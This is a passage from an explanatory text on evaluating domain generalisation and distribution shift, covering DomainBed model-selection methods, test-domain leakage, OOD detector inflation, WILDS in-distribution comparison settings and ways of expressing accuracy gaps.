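Trying more hyperparameter settings increases the effect. On PACS, going from 20 to 100 settings raised ERM's oracle score from 86.7% to 88.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the setting on the training domains instead, the score fell slightly, from 85.5% to 85.2%.

Oracle selection can also make one method appear better than another if only that method uses it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. On the tinted digits of Colored MNIST, IRM scores 52.0% and ERM 51.5% when both are tuned on validation data from the training domains. With oracle selection, IRM scores 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. A paper that compared IRM tuned by oracle selection with ERM tuned on training-domain data would report a 16-point advantage for IRM.

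### Three selection methods

DomainBed has three methods for model selection. Suppose there are four hospitals, A to D, and D is the test domain. DomainBed first splits each hospital's data at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).

Training-domain validation trains one model per setting on the large parts of A, B and C, and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on their small parts combined. It assumes that the test domain is similar to the training domains, so that the setting that works best on new data from A, B and C also works best on D.

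In leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer trains three models for each setting: one on A and B, one on A and C, and one on B and C. Each model is tested on the training hospital it has not seen, and the three accuracies are averaged. The developer then picks the setting with the highest average and retrains with it on A, B and C together. This method assumes that all four hospitals are draws from a common population, so that a setting that transfers well among A, B and C should also transfer well to D.

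This inner loop is separate from the leave-one-domain-out evaluation around it. It never uses D, and its accuracies serve only to choose a setting. The outer loop then scores the retrained model on D, and the whole procedure repeats with C as the test domain, which may lead to different hyperparameters. The two loops are easy to confuse. A developer who runs the outer evaluation for 20 settings and reports the one with the best average has tuned on every test domain, even though no model trained on its own test domain.

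Oracle selection trains on the large parts of A, B and C and picks the setting that does best on the small part of D. Because it uses labels from D, it needs no assumption about how D relates to the other hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, but they include it to see how much a better selection method might gain. They limit it to 20 queries per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting. Without some limit the exercise would be meaningless, since one could simply train on D. Each query uses only the final checkpoint, so D cannot be used to decide when to stop training. The other two methods may choose among checkpoints, so the oracle result can be too low as well as too high. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of test images instead of queries, but the results varied too much.

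Some researchers defend tuning on the test domain. *Moment Alignment* (2025) uses test-domain selection for its main results, on the grounds that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least some data from the new domain. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports results with and without test-domain selection, but warns that it leaks test information and is unattainable in practice. The argument for it describes careful deployment reasonably well, but a hospital with labelled scans from the new domain could also train on them. A fair comparison would then have to give every method the same labels and include ordinary training on them as a baseline.

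WILDS reserves a separate OOD validation set, which in the Dutch tumour benchmark is the fourth hospital. Each setting needs only one training run, and the selected model is tested without retraining. This method assumes that a setting which transfers well to the fourth hospital will also transfer well to the fifth. Its drawbacks are that the choice of setting depends on one hospital, which may be unusual, and that this hospital's data can't be used for training.

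Test information can leak even when researchers follow any of these rules. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that it can enter through the range of hyperparameters they search. For example, if they have already seen which learning rates do well on the PACS sketches, they can restrict the search to those rates, and the selection that follows will appear not to have used the held-out domain.

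### The DomainBed comparison

For the ICLR 2021 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with 13 domain generalisation methods on seven image datasets. For each method and test domain, all three model selection procedures chose among the same 20 random hyperparameter settings. With three repetitions of the whole study, this came to 58,000 trained models. For the first version, from July 2020, they trained 45,900 models to compare nine methods, including ERM.

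The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and for CORAL, which aligns the features of the training domains.

| Selection method | ERM, 2020 version | ERM, ICLR 2021 | CORAL, 2020 version | CORAL, ICLR 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

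The main finding of the ICLR version is that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, but its table contains one exception. With leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points, and most of that lead comes from Terra Incognita, Colored MNIST and Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles. With the other two selection methods, no algorithm leads ERM by more than 0.9 points. In the 2020 version, no lead exceeds one point with any of the three methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found none of the improvements over ERM statistically significant, so the exception does little to weaken their conclusion.

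Many of the specialised methods are ERM plus a penalty, and a hyperparameter search can set that penalty close to zero, which is one reason for the near-ties. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points.

Leave-one-domain-out validation does worse than training-domain validation, even though it imitates the real task. ERM's accuracy is 3.4 points lower on average, but over 60% of that loss comes from Colored MNIST. When one of the two domains with similar colour rules is the test domain, the two remaining training domains have opposite rules. The inner loop trains on one and tests on the other, so a model that has learned the colour rule scores far below 50%. A setting under which the network learns almost nothing scores about 50% and is selected instead. This is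 probably why ERM gets 50.0% on the first domain with leave-one-domain-out validation but 71.7% with training-domain validation. On four of the other six datasets, ERM's results under the two methods differ by less than one point. The exceptions are PACS (2.5 points) and Terra Incognita (4.7 points).

The benefit of oracle selection is just as uneven. The text of the ICLR version reports a gain of 2.3 points for ERM, but the averages in its table differ by 2.1. ERM gains 6.9 points on Terra Incognita and 6.3 on Colored MNIST, but between −0.2 and 1.2 on the other five datasets. Using the oracle may therefore decide a paper's result on one benchmark and hardly matter on another.

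### What later studies have found

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the conclusion about ERM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a finding that ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ERM, outperforms all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. It also proves that pooled ERM is not optimal when the relation between input and label changes across domains, and that a method using information about each input's domain can do better. This is consistent with the DomainBed comparison because ordinary ERM has no such information at prediction time.

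The largest new study uses data from phone motion sensors. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs. They held out one of six datasets at a time and, in a second test, one of four positions on the body. None of the 12 alternative training objectives significantly beat ERM in either test. ERM++ came closest across datasets, with a non-significant gain of 0.8 points.

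Changing other parts of the system produced larger gains. DDG, a module that adapts the network's filters to each input, added 1.4 points across datasets on its own. The best combination of objective, initial weights and module beat plain ERM by 2.9 points across datasets and 4.9 across body positions. Those two figures are probably too high, because Napoli and Borin ranked the 260 combinations (13 objectives, five initialisations and four module options) by accuracy on the test domains. Picking the winner this way was a form of oracle selection, even though they chose hyperparameters and checkpoints using only the training domains. DDG appears in all of the ten best combinations across datasets and nine of the ten best across positions, which is better evidence that the module helps than any single winner's score.

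They also measured how much better checkpoint selection would help. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy on the training domains captured only 53% of the gain available to an oracle across datasets, and 26% across body positions. They evaluated each model every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, which gives the oracle about 100 checkpoints per run to choose from. Some of its gain therefore comes from chance fluctuations, and no realistic method could recover all of it.

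Researchers have looked for better rules for choosing hyperparameters using only the training domains, so far without much success. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, designed a rule using test results from two datasets, fixed it, and then tried it on two new ones. For each test domain, the rule takes 64 hyperparameter settings and keeps the 16 with the best training-domain validation scores. It then picks the one with the highest inner leave-one-domain-out average minus the standard deviation across domains, which penalises inconsistency.

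The rule changed accuracy by +0.097 points compared with plain training-domain validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, which allows for a modest benefit or a modest harm. It did better on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine. The search worked, since it found a setting with a better inner score in all 14 cases, but the inner score was a poor predictor of accuracy on the test domain.

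Zaveri suggests several possible reasons, without claiming to have separated them. With four domains, the inner models train on two domains and the final model on three, so the best hyperparameters may differ. The inner score is also based on very few domains, and picking the maximum of many noisy scores tends to select settings that scored well by chance. A score can also identify bad settings without ranking the best ones correctly. On Office-Home, the inner average ranked the 64 settings almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98 with test accuracy). Yet across the two development datasets, the setting it ranked first was on average 2.1 points below the best available, compared with 0.9 points for training-domain validation.

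Liu and colleagues tried a less ambitious change. They kept the checkpoints whose validation accuracy on the training domains was within half a point of the best, then chose among them by the quality of their predicted probabilities. Over 360 training runs, this slightly improved the probabilities on the test domains. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The accuracy filter was essential. Without it, choosing by calibration error (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy) picked the untrained network in 94% of runs on Office-Home. That network was right about 2.5% of the time, but its confidence was also low, so its calibration error was small.

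### The same mistake in out-of-distribution detection

A related experiment shows how large the inflation can become when developers fit more than a few hyperparameters to the target data. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) examines OOD detectors that use the internal features of a trained image classifier to score how unfamiliar an image is. Developers often fit such a score using some images from an OOD dataset and then test it on others from the same dataset. This shows that the detector has not memorised individual images, but not whether it recognises unfamiliar images in general or only that one dataset.

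Lee and Kang separated the two by fitting each detector twice. For a target dataset t, the first fit used half of the familiar images and half of t. The second fit replaced the images from t with halves of the other OOD datasets. They tested both fits on the same remaining images. The inflation is the average of w(t) − h(t) over all target datasets, where w(t) is the AUC of the first fit and h(t) is the AUC of the second. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet with five OOD datasets, and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) with six OOD datasets.

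The table gives AUC as a percentage.

| Detector | ImageNet: reported | ImageNet: held out | CIFAR-100: reported | CIFAR-100: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, nothing fitted | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, tuned on the target dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| One constant, tuned on a designated validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| Linear fit on the network's features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

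On ImageNet, the linear fit appears to beat the fixed formula by 9.8 points under the usual test, but the gain is only 2.5 points when the target dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, it appears to gain 13.7 points under the usual test but loses 6.1 when the target dataset is held out. The practical difference between the two tests is larger than the difference in AUC. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the ImageNet detector misses 5% of unfamiliar images under the usual test and 35% when the target dataset is held out.

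A simple formula accounts for most of the inflation. Let Δ_t be the vector from the average familiar image to the average image of dataset t in the feature space, after rescaling by the spread of the data. A linear detector fitted on t can point straight along Δ_t. One fitted on the other datasets points along their average displacement, at some angle θ_t to Δ_t. The separation it loses is

‖Δ_t‖ · (1 − cos θ_t)

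If all the OOD datasets lie in the same direction from the familiar images, the angle is zero and holding one out does no harm. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

Lee and Kang gave one detector an image's distances to all the known classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted distances. Information about which classes an image lies near apparently helps a detector recognise a particular dataset. The number of fitted parameters was not the main cause of the inflation.

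The single constant tuned on a designated validation dataset showed no inflation, but it barely improved on the fixed formula. The test is imperfect because the benchmark's reported results include the designated dataset. The other four or five datasets are separate from the tuning data.

These numbers are for detection, so we can't use them to estimate how much oracle selection inflates a classifier's accuracy. A linear fit can adjust hundreds or thousands of weights to the target dataset, whereas DomainBed's oracle picks one of 20 finished models. But the reason for the inflation also applies to classifiers, so a developer who wants to know how well a choice works on a new source has to keep that entire source out of both training and tuning.

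## Choosing the in-distribution score to compare with

In one WILDS dataset, the classifier has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received. It is right 29.9% of the time on experimental batches that supplied no training data, and the tumour classifier is right about 70% of the time at the fifth hospital. To measure how much accuracy each classifier loses on a new source, one also needs its ID score. The cell classifier is right only 35.9% of the time on further images from its training batches, so its gap is 6 points, while the tumour classifier's is 23. The size of a gap also depends on which of several ID scores one uses.

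### Difficulty and loss from the shift

Let A(S,T) be the accuracy on distribution T of a model trained on distribution S. If P is the training distribution and Q the new one, the usual gap is A(P,P) − A(P,Q). Both scores come from one model, but the test examples differ, and those from Q may be harder for any model. Adding and subtracting A(Q,Q), the accuracy on Q of a model that also trained on Q, separates the two effects:

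A(P,P) − A(P,Q) = [A(P,P) − A(Q,Q)] + [A(Q,Q) − A(P,Q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between P and Q for models trained on the same distribution they are tested on. The second is the loss from the shift, which is how much lower a model's accuracy on Q is when it is trained on P instead of Q. The table shows this calculation for four new hospitals, using invented numbers.

| New hospital | A(P,P) | A(Q,Q) | A(P,Q) | Usual gap | Difficulty | Loss from the shift |
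|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 90 | 78 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| X | 90 | 80 | 78 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 90 | 98 | 90 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Z | 90 | 75 | 78 | 12 | 15 | −3 |

Hospitals W, X and Z have the same gap. Local training data would recover all of it at W but only 2 points at X. At Z, the imported model beats a local one, which can happen when the local training set is small. Y has no gap because its images are easier than the training images, but the model still scores 8 points lower there than it could.

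A case close to hospital Y occurs in real data. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories. It scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, shoes and jewellery, so the usual gap was only 0.2 points. A model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing, which means the shift lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The clothing model had no more training reviews than the first, so extra data can't explain its higher score.

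In another of their datasets, the task is to predict where on the genome a protein called MAX attaches. Average precision was 68.3 on the training cell types and 45.0 on liver, but even a model trained on liver data reached only 57.6 on liver. Therefore, 10.7 points of the 23.3-point gap reflect difficulty and 12.6 reflect the shift. The liver data came from a human donor and were noisier than the data from most of the laboratory cell lines.

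Sometimes a performance gap arises almost entirely because one domain is harder to predict than another. Koh and colleagues also trained a model on New York police stops to predict whether the stopped pedestrian had a weapon. They set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of all weapons. Among the pedestrians it flagged, 13.5% of Black pedestrians and 36.2% of white pedestrians had a weapon. The figure for Black pedestrians was 13.1% when the model was trained only on their stops, so the mixture of groups in the training data did not explain the gap. Koh and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may predict the outcome less well for some groups.

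*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) uses the same split for language tasks. They call the usual gap the source drop and the loss from the shift the target drop. They measured both for more than 14,000 combinations of model and domain shift, with equal amounts of labelled data from each domain of a task. In many cases only one drop was positive, and a large source drop often meant the new domain was harder.

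Differences in difficulty cancel out in an average over all pairs of domains, because each domain's own score A(T,T) is added as often as it is subtracted. Torralba and Efros used this design with six datasets and training sets of equal size. The average fall in their car scores, from 53.4 to 27.5, is therefore a loss from the shift, but the fall in any single row of their table may reflect differences in difficulty instead.

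The usual gap is still a common measure of the shift itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines the shift as the difference in one classifier's average loss between two distributions, and treats a large difference as a sign that the model struggles to generalise. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) defines its "shift gap" similarly, but warns that changes in the inputs, the label frequencies or the relation between inputs and labels can all affect it.

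Measured scores also contain errors that the formula leaves out. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) splits the change in a model's loss between an old test set and a new one into the advantage developers gained by adapting the model to the old test set, the effect of the new distribution, and chance in drawing the new examples. The effect of the new distribution still combines difficulty with the performance lost to the shift. This matters for newly collected test sets such as ImageNetV2, which may be harder than the originals.

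### Five in-distribution settings

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain an ID score. The table shows what each one requires.

| Setting | The ID model trains on | The ID score comes from | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Q | Q | A training set from Q as large as the one from P |
| Mixed-to-test | P and Q | Q | Enough from Q for some training and a separate test |
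| Train-to-train | P | P | A held-out part of P |
| Average | P | All test groups together | Only the existing test data |
| Random split | A random part of P and Q pooled | Another random part | Only the existing data, reshuffled |

The test-to-test score is A(Q,Q), so the gap is exactly the loss from the shift. If the training set from Q is too small, the ID score is too low and the loss looks smaller than it is. Koh and colleagues don't use this setting for any of the ten WILDS datasets, because most of the data in each belong to P.

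Mixed-to-test also keeps the test distribution fixed, but it needs far fewer labels from Q. The developer usually replaces some training examples from P with examples from Q, so that the training set stays the same size. The model has to fit both distributions and may do worse on Q than a specialised model, so this setting tends to understate the loss in performance.

Train-to-train gives the usual gap. It takes the least compute because the same model supplies both scores, but it does not control for difficulty, so the gap is too large if Q is harder than P and too small if Q is easier. This error should be small when there are many domains and they are split at random between training and test. For wildlife photographs, Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training and 48 to the test set and considered train-to-train good enough, though they note that individual cameras differ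 a lot.

The average setting applies when the OOD score is the result on the worst group. The gap is the average over everyone minus that result, so both chance and inherently harder groups can widen it. In a dataset of Amazon reviews grouped by reviewer, accuracy was 71.9% on average and 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues calculated that random variation alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4% if the model were equally accurate for everyone. Chance alone could therefore produce about 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap.

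With a random split, both the training and the test data change, so the measured gap can be too large or too small. Koh and colleagues use a random split for a dataset of molecules grouped by their core structure, or scaffold. Average precision is 34.4 on the random split and 27.2 on new scaffolds. Each scaffold in the official test set belongs to a single molecule, so half of a test domain cannot be moved into training. The random test set includes molecules whose scaffold does not occur in training, so the ID score is probably too low and the gap too small.

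All the WILDS gaps are slightly too small for another reason. Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters on the OOD validation set and reused them for the ID models, which would have scored slightly higher with hyperparameters tuned for them.

### How the choice changes a measured gap

In the WILDS wheat dataset, a detector must draw a box around every wheat head, the part of the plant that holds the grain. Accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, false boxes and missed heads. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America and Australia. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and tightly packed heads are hard to tell apart whatever data the detector trained on.

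The European model scored 77.1% on further European photographs and 51.2% on the test regions, a train-to-train gap of 25.9 points. For a mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the European training photographs with half of the test photographs and tested on the other half. On those photographs, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the European model 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. Roughly half of the original gap apparently arose because the photographs from the test regions are harder. This estimate could be too high or too low. Only about a quarter of the mixed model's training photographs came from the new regions, which may have lowered its score, but that quarter showed the same fields on the same days as the test photographs, which will have raised it.

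The choice matters even more for individual fields. The European model scored 16.0% on one set of photographs from Maricopa, Arizona, and 53.2% on one from Manhattan, Kansas. Compared with its 77.1% in Europe, it lost 61 points in Arizona and 24 in Kansas. But the mixed model scored only 34.7% on the Arizona photographs and 73.5% on the Kansas ones. The Arizona photographs have strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves. The mixed-to-test gaps are 18.7 points in Arizona and 20.3 in Kansas, so the shift lowered the score by about the same amount in both places.

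Controlling for difficulty can also make a gap larger. For the cell images, the gap grows from 6.0 to 9.9 points, because the mixed-to-test score is 39.8% rather than 35.9%. The test batches contain slightly more of the cell type that the classifier handles best. However, both ID scores may be somewhat too high, because the laboratory photographed each well twice, and the ID models trained on one photograph and were tested on the other.

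For the tumour images, Koh and colleagues added one of the fifth hospital's ten slides to the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This shows that much of the loss came from the shift. Accuracy was still ten points below the 93% at the training hospitals, which may be because the fifth hospital's slides are harder or because one slide is not enough to learn from.

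### A specialised model or a shared one

Test-to-test and mixed-to-test scores can differ even with unlimited data. In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) built an artificial dataset of signals that shows this clearly. The high-frequency part of a signal indicates the right label 75% of the time in every domain. The low-frequency part indicates it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but 10% of the time in the test domain.

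ERM learns to use the low-frequency part of the signal. This should give about 85% accuracy on the training domains, but it gives 9.8% on the test domain. A model trained only on the test domain could reverse the low-frequency rule and reach 90% accuracy. But a single model that does not know which domain a signal comes from cannot guarantee more than about 75% on all three. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues report an ID score of 74.5%, about what a model trained on all three domains would get, which makes the gap 64.7 points. The gap would be about 75 points with a train-to-train score and about 80 with a test-to-test score.

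Something similar can happen in real data. For a second protein, JUND, Koh and colleagues made each of six cell types the test domain in turn. Average precision was 54.1 on the training cell types and 42.9 on the unseen one. Models trained only on the test cell type scored 62.4. Differences in difficulty between cell types can't explain why 62.4 is higher than 54.1, because all six filled each role equally often. The network apparently couldn't fit several cell types at once, although its results also varied a lot between runs. Koh and colleagues concluded that a more robust training method was unlikely to help much.

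Sharing a model across domains does not always hurt performance. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) varied the proportions of P and Q in the training data of networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. For four natural shifts, training on a suitable mixture roughly closed the gap on Q and kept performance on P high. For a test set filtered for difficult examples, there was hardly any gap, so training on similar examples made little difference.

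The better comparison depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to label its own slides and train its own model needs the test-to-test score. Researchers who want one model for all hospitals need the mixed-to-test score, because the test-to-test score may be impossible for any shared model to achieve.

### Cross-validation over pooled domains

A developer who has labelled data from several domains can get a mixed-to-test score by running ordinary cross-validation on the pooled data and breaking the results down by domain. If the domains are hospitals, the score for hospital D comes from models trained on data from the other hospitals and most of the data from D. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation gives the OOD score for D, and the difference between the two scores is the mixed-to-test gap.

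*SOAK* (Hocking, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a single procedure. For each domain and fold, it keeps the test examples fixed and trains three models: "Same" on the rest of that domain, "Other" on the other domains, and "All" on both. In WILDS terms, "Same" is test-to-test, "All" is mixed-to-test, and "Other" gives the OOD score.

However, the three training sets differ in size. With four hospitals, 1,000 images from each and ten folds, "Same" has 900 training images, "Other" has 2,700 and "All" has 3,600. If "All" beats "Other", part of its lead may come from having 900 more images, regardless of which hospital they came from. Removing 900 images at random from "All" leaves 2,700, about 675 from each hospital, and makes the comparison fair. "Same" has only a third as many images as "Other". Hocking and colleagues point out that "Other" can be more accurate than "Same" if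 it has more data, which would make the loss from the shift look negative.

Leave-one-domain-out evaluation can also provide a size-matched comparison without extra training, if the developer holds back some examples from every domain. With four hospitals, three of the four models train on hospital D and two others, while the fourth trains on every hospital except D. The training sets are the same size if the hospitals are equally large. The ID score is the first three models' average accuracy on held-back images from D, and the OOD score is the fourth model's accuracy on the same images.

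When the developer averages over all four hospitals with equal weight, this mixed-to-test gap equals the average train-to-train gap, because both use the same scores in a different order. The usual gap is therefore less misleading as an average over a full leave-one-domain-out evaluation than for one fixed test domain, where it still includes differences in difficulty.

### Points, error ratios and shares

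After choosing the two scores, the evaluator must decide how to express the difference. Suppose system A falls from 95% in-distribution to 85% out-of-distribution, and system B falls from 60% to 51%.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost | 10 | 9 |
| OOD error divided by ID error | 15/5 = 3.0 | 49/40 = 1.2 |
| Share of ID accuracy lost | 10/95 = 11% | 9/60 = 15% |

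System A looks worse by the first two measures and system B by the third. The gap in percentage points is the number of extra mistakes to expect per hundred inputs. The error ratio is useful when people have to correct the mistakes, since they would have three times as much work with A as its ID test suggested. But the ratio becomes very large when the ID error is close to zero, even if the system still makes few mistakes out of distribution.

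The share of accuracy lost doesn't account for the accuracy that guessing would achieve. With two equally common classes, guessing is right 50% of the time, so A falls from 45 points above chance to 35, losing 22% of its advantage over guessing, while B falls from 10 points above chance to 1, losing 90%. By the same calculation, the tumour classifier loses 53% of its advantage, compared with 25% of its accuracy. Its error rate rises by a factor of 4.4.

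A score's units limit how it can be compared with other scores. One of Gagnon-Audet and colleagues' datasets is for forecasting electricity demand, and the typical error on it rises from 232 to 397. The difference of 165 is in units of demand, so it can't be averaged with gaps in accuracy, but the ratio of 1.7 has no units.

However the gap is expressed, it can shrink because the in-distribution score falls. On a WILDS code-completion task, ERM scores 75.4% in-distribution and 67.9% out-of-distribution, while IRM scores 67.3% and 64.3%. IRM's gap is 3.0 points compared with ERM's 7.5, but IRM is less accurate on both familiar and new code.

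### Where in the network the error arises

Comparing whole models shows how much accuracy the shift costs, but not what went wrong inside the network. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, look for the cause by dividing a network into two parts. The feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers, and the head, here a single linear layer, turns those numbers into a label. They keep the trained feature extractor fixed and measure four error rates:

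- e₀′ is the error of the trained head on the training domains.
- e₁′ is the error on the test domains of a new head fitted to the test domains.
- e₂′ is the error on the test domains of a new head fitted to the training and test domains together.
- e₃′ is the error of the trained head on the test domains, which is the ordinary OOD error.

The OOD error is then a sum of four parts:

e₃′ = e₀′ + (e₁′ − e₀′) + (e₂′ − e₁′) + (e₃′ − e₂′)

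For example, if the error rates were 5%, 12%, 15% and 30%, the parts would be 5, 7, 3 and 15 points. The first 5 points are errors the model makes even on familiar domains. The next 7 arise because the features separate the classes less well in the new domain, so even a head made for that domain makes more mistakes. The next 3 come from using one head for both old and new domains. The last 15 are avoidable in principle, because a better shared head exists for the same features, but training did not produce it.

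The new heads correspond to test-to-test and mixed-to-test comparisons in which only the last layer is retrained, so they need little compute. However, a high e₁′ could mean either that the feature extractor discarded information needed for the new domain or that the new domain is harder. The method also assumes that the classes are equally common in every domain.

Galstyan and colleagues applied it to ERM and six other training methods on two datasets, and found different causes. On a version of Colored MNIST with new colours in each domain, the error on an unseen domain was usually above 80%, although the features still separated the digits almost perfectly within each domain. The error came from the last two parts of the sum, because either the classes did not line up across domains or the trained head did not suit the new domain. Only one method, which penalises domain information in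 the features, solved the problem. At the right penalty strength, its error was 9% on both the training and test sets.

On the Dutch tumour images, e₁′ − e₀′ was the largest part for the better models, so a new head would not have been enough. Galstyan and colleagues therefore tried different features, freezing the feature extractor of a network pretrained on ImageNet and training only the head on the three training hospitals. The error at the fifth hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, close to the 6.2% they estimated for the best shared head.

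Such estimates can be off by a few points. At the fourth hospital, one trained head had an error of 9.7%, lower than the 12.3% estimated for the best possible head. The comparison with the original network also changed the architecture and added pretraining, so it can't show whether ordinary training on the three hospitals damaged the features or never produced good ones.

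## Measured gaps in images, medicine and field data

In 2021 Koh and colleagues measured the gap for ordinary training (ERM) on all ten WILDS datasets. In nine of them, the test data come from domains that supplied no training data, such as new hospitals, new cameras or later years. The table lists eight of the nine, leaving out the Amazon reviews because the gap there is between the average reviewer and those the model predicts worst, rather than between familiar and new reviewers. Scores run from 0 to 100, except in the last row, which gives correlations.

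| Data and new domains | Training domains | Metric | ID setting | ID score (2021) | OOD score (2021) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches, new hospital | 3 hospitals | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Satellite images, later years | 11 years in 5 regions | Accuracy in the worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Camera-trap photographs, new cameras | 243 cameras | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
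| Wheat fields, new countries | 18 photo sessions | Accuracy per session, averaged | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Cell images, new batches | 33 batches | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Code completion, new repositories | Over 5,300 repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| Molecules, new scaffolds | Over 40,000 scaffolds | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
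| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Part of 23 countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The gaps cannot be ranked against each other because the metrics and ID settings differ between rows. They also cannot be used to estimate how common large gaps are, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large gap.

The satellite row combines changes in region and time, which make each other worse. The task is to name the type of building or land use in an image. Accuracy hardly differs between world regions when the test images come from the same years as the training images, but on images from later years it is about 55% in the Americas and 33% in Africa.

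The other two WILDS datasets measure gaps between groups of people. One contains online comments, and all of its identity groups occur in training. The model's overall accuracy on these comments is 92.2%, but its lowest accuracy on any group is 56.0%, where a group is either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention a particular identity. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, raised that score to 70.0%, but it did not raise the OOD score on any of the eight datasets in the table. The 18.1-point gap for Amazon reviews concerns reviewers who were not in the training data, but Koh and colleagues found similar differences among reviewers who were.

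### What changes between hospitals and between cameras

The tumour classifier's error rate rises more than fourfold at the fifth hospital, from 6.8% to 29.7%. Both figures are averages over ten training runs that differed only in random seed. At the fifth hospital, the standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, two runs of the same method will differ there by more than ten points about a quarter of the time. The ten-run average has a standard error of only about 2 points, so the gap is clearly large. But comparing two methods using one run of each is close to worthless on these data, and Koh and colleagues ask anyone who submits results to do ten runs.

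Accuracy is higher at the fourth hospital, which was used for tuning. It reaches 84.9%, a gap of 8.3 points, though the tuning inflates this result slightly. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats the experiment with the same type of network but selects the checkpoint on the training hospitals. Accuracy was 96.6% on familiar hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out ones. The lowest figure is only three points below the 2021 average for the fifth hospital, well within the spread between runs. However, the error is now 9.6 times the ID error, up from 4.4 times, mostly because the ID error halved.

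Differences in staining are the most likely cause of this gap, and developers can correct for them. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same slides that closed the gap with specialised stain augmentation, which varies the colours of the training images. They left it out of their own baseline because they wanted to test general-purpose methods. A developer who takes no precautions about colour can therefore see a gap of 23 points at a new hospital, but a pathology laboratory that knows about staining should be able to do better.

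Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a photograph when something warm or moving passes. Each one photographs the same background and mostly the same resident animals, so a network can learn to associate a particular clearing with a particular species. At a new camera, the vegetation, light, viewing angle and mix of animals are different. About a third of the photographs contain no animal, and "empty" is one of the 182 classes.

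The main metric here is macro F1. The F1 score of a species combines precision (how many of the photographs given that label really show it) with recall (how many photographs of the species the model finds). Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. Accuracy counts photographs instead, and common classes dominate it. Koh and colleagues tested the same models on two groups of new cameras:

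| Test photographs | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, other days | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| 32 new cameras, for validation | 37.4 | 62.7 |
| 48 new cameras, for the final test | 31.0 | 71.6 |

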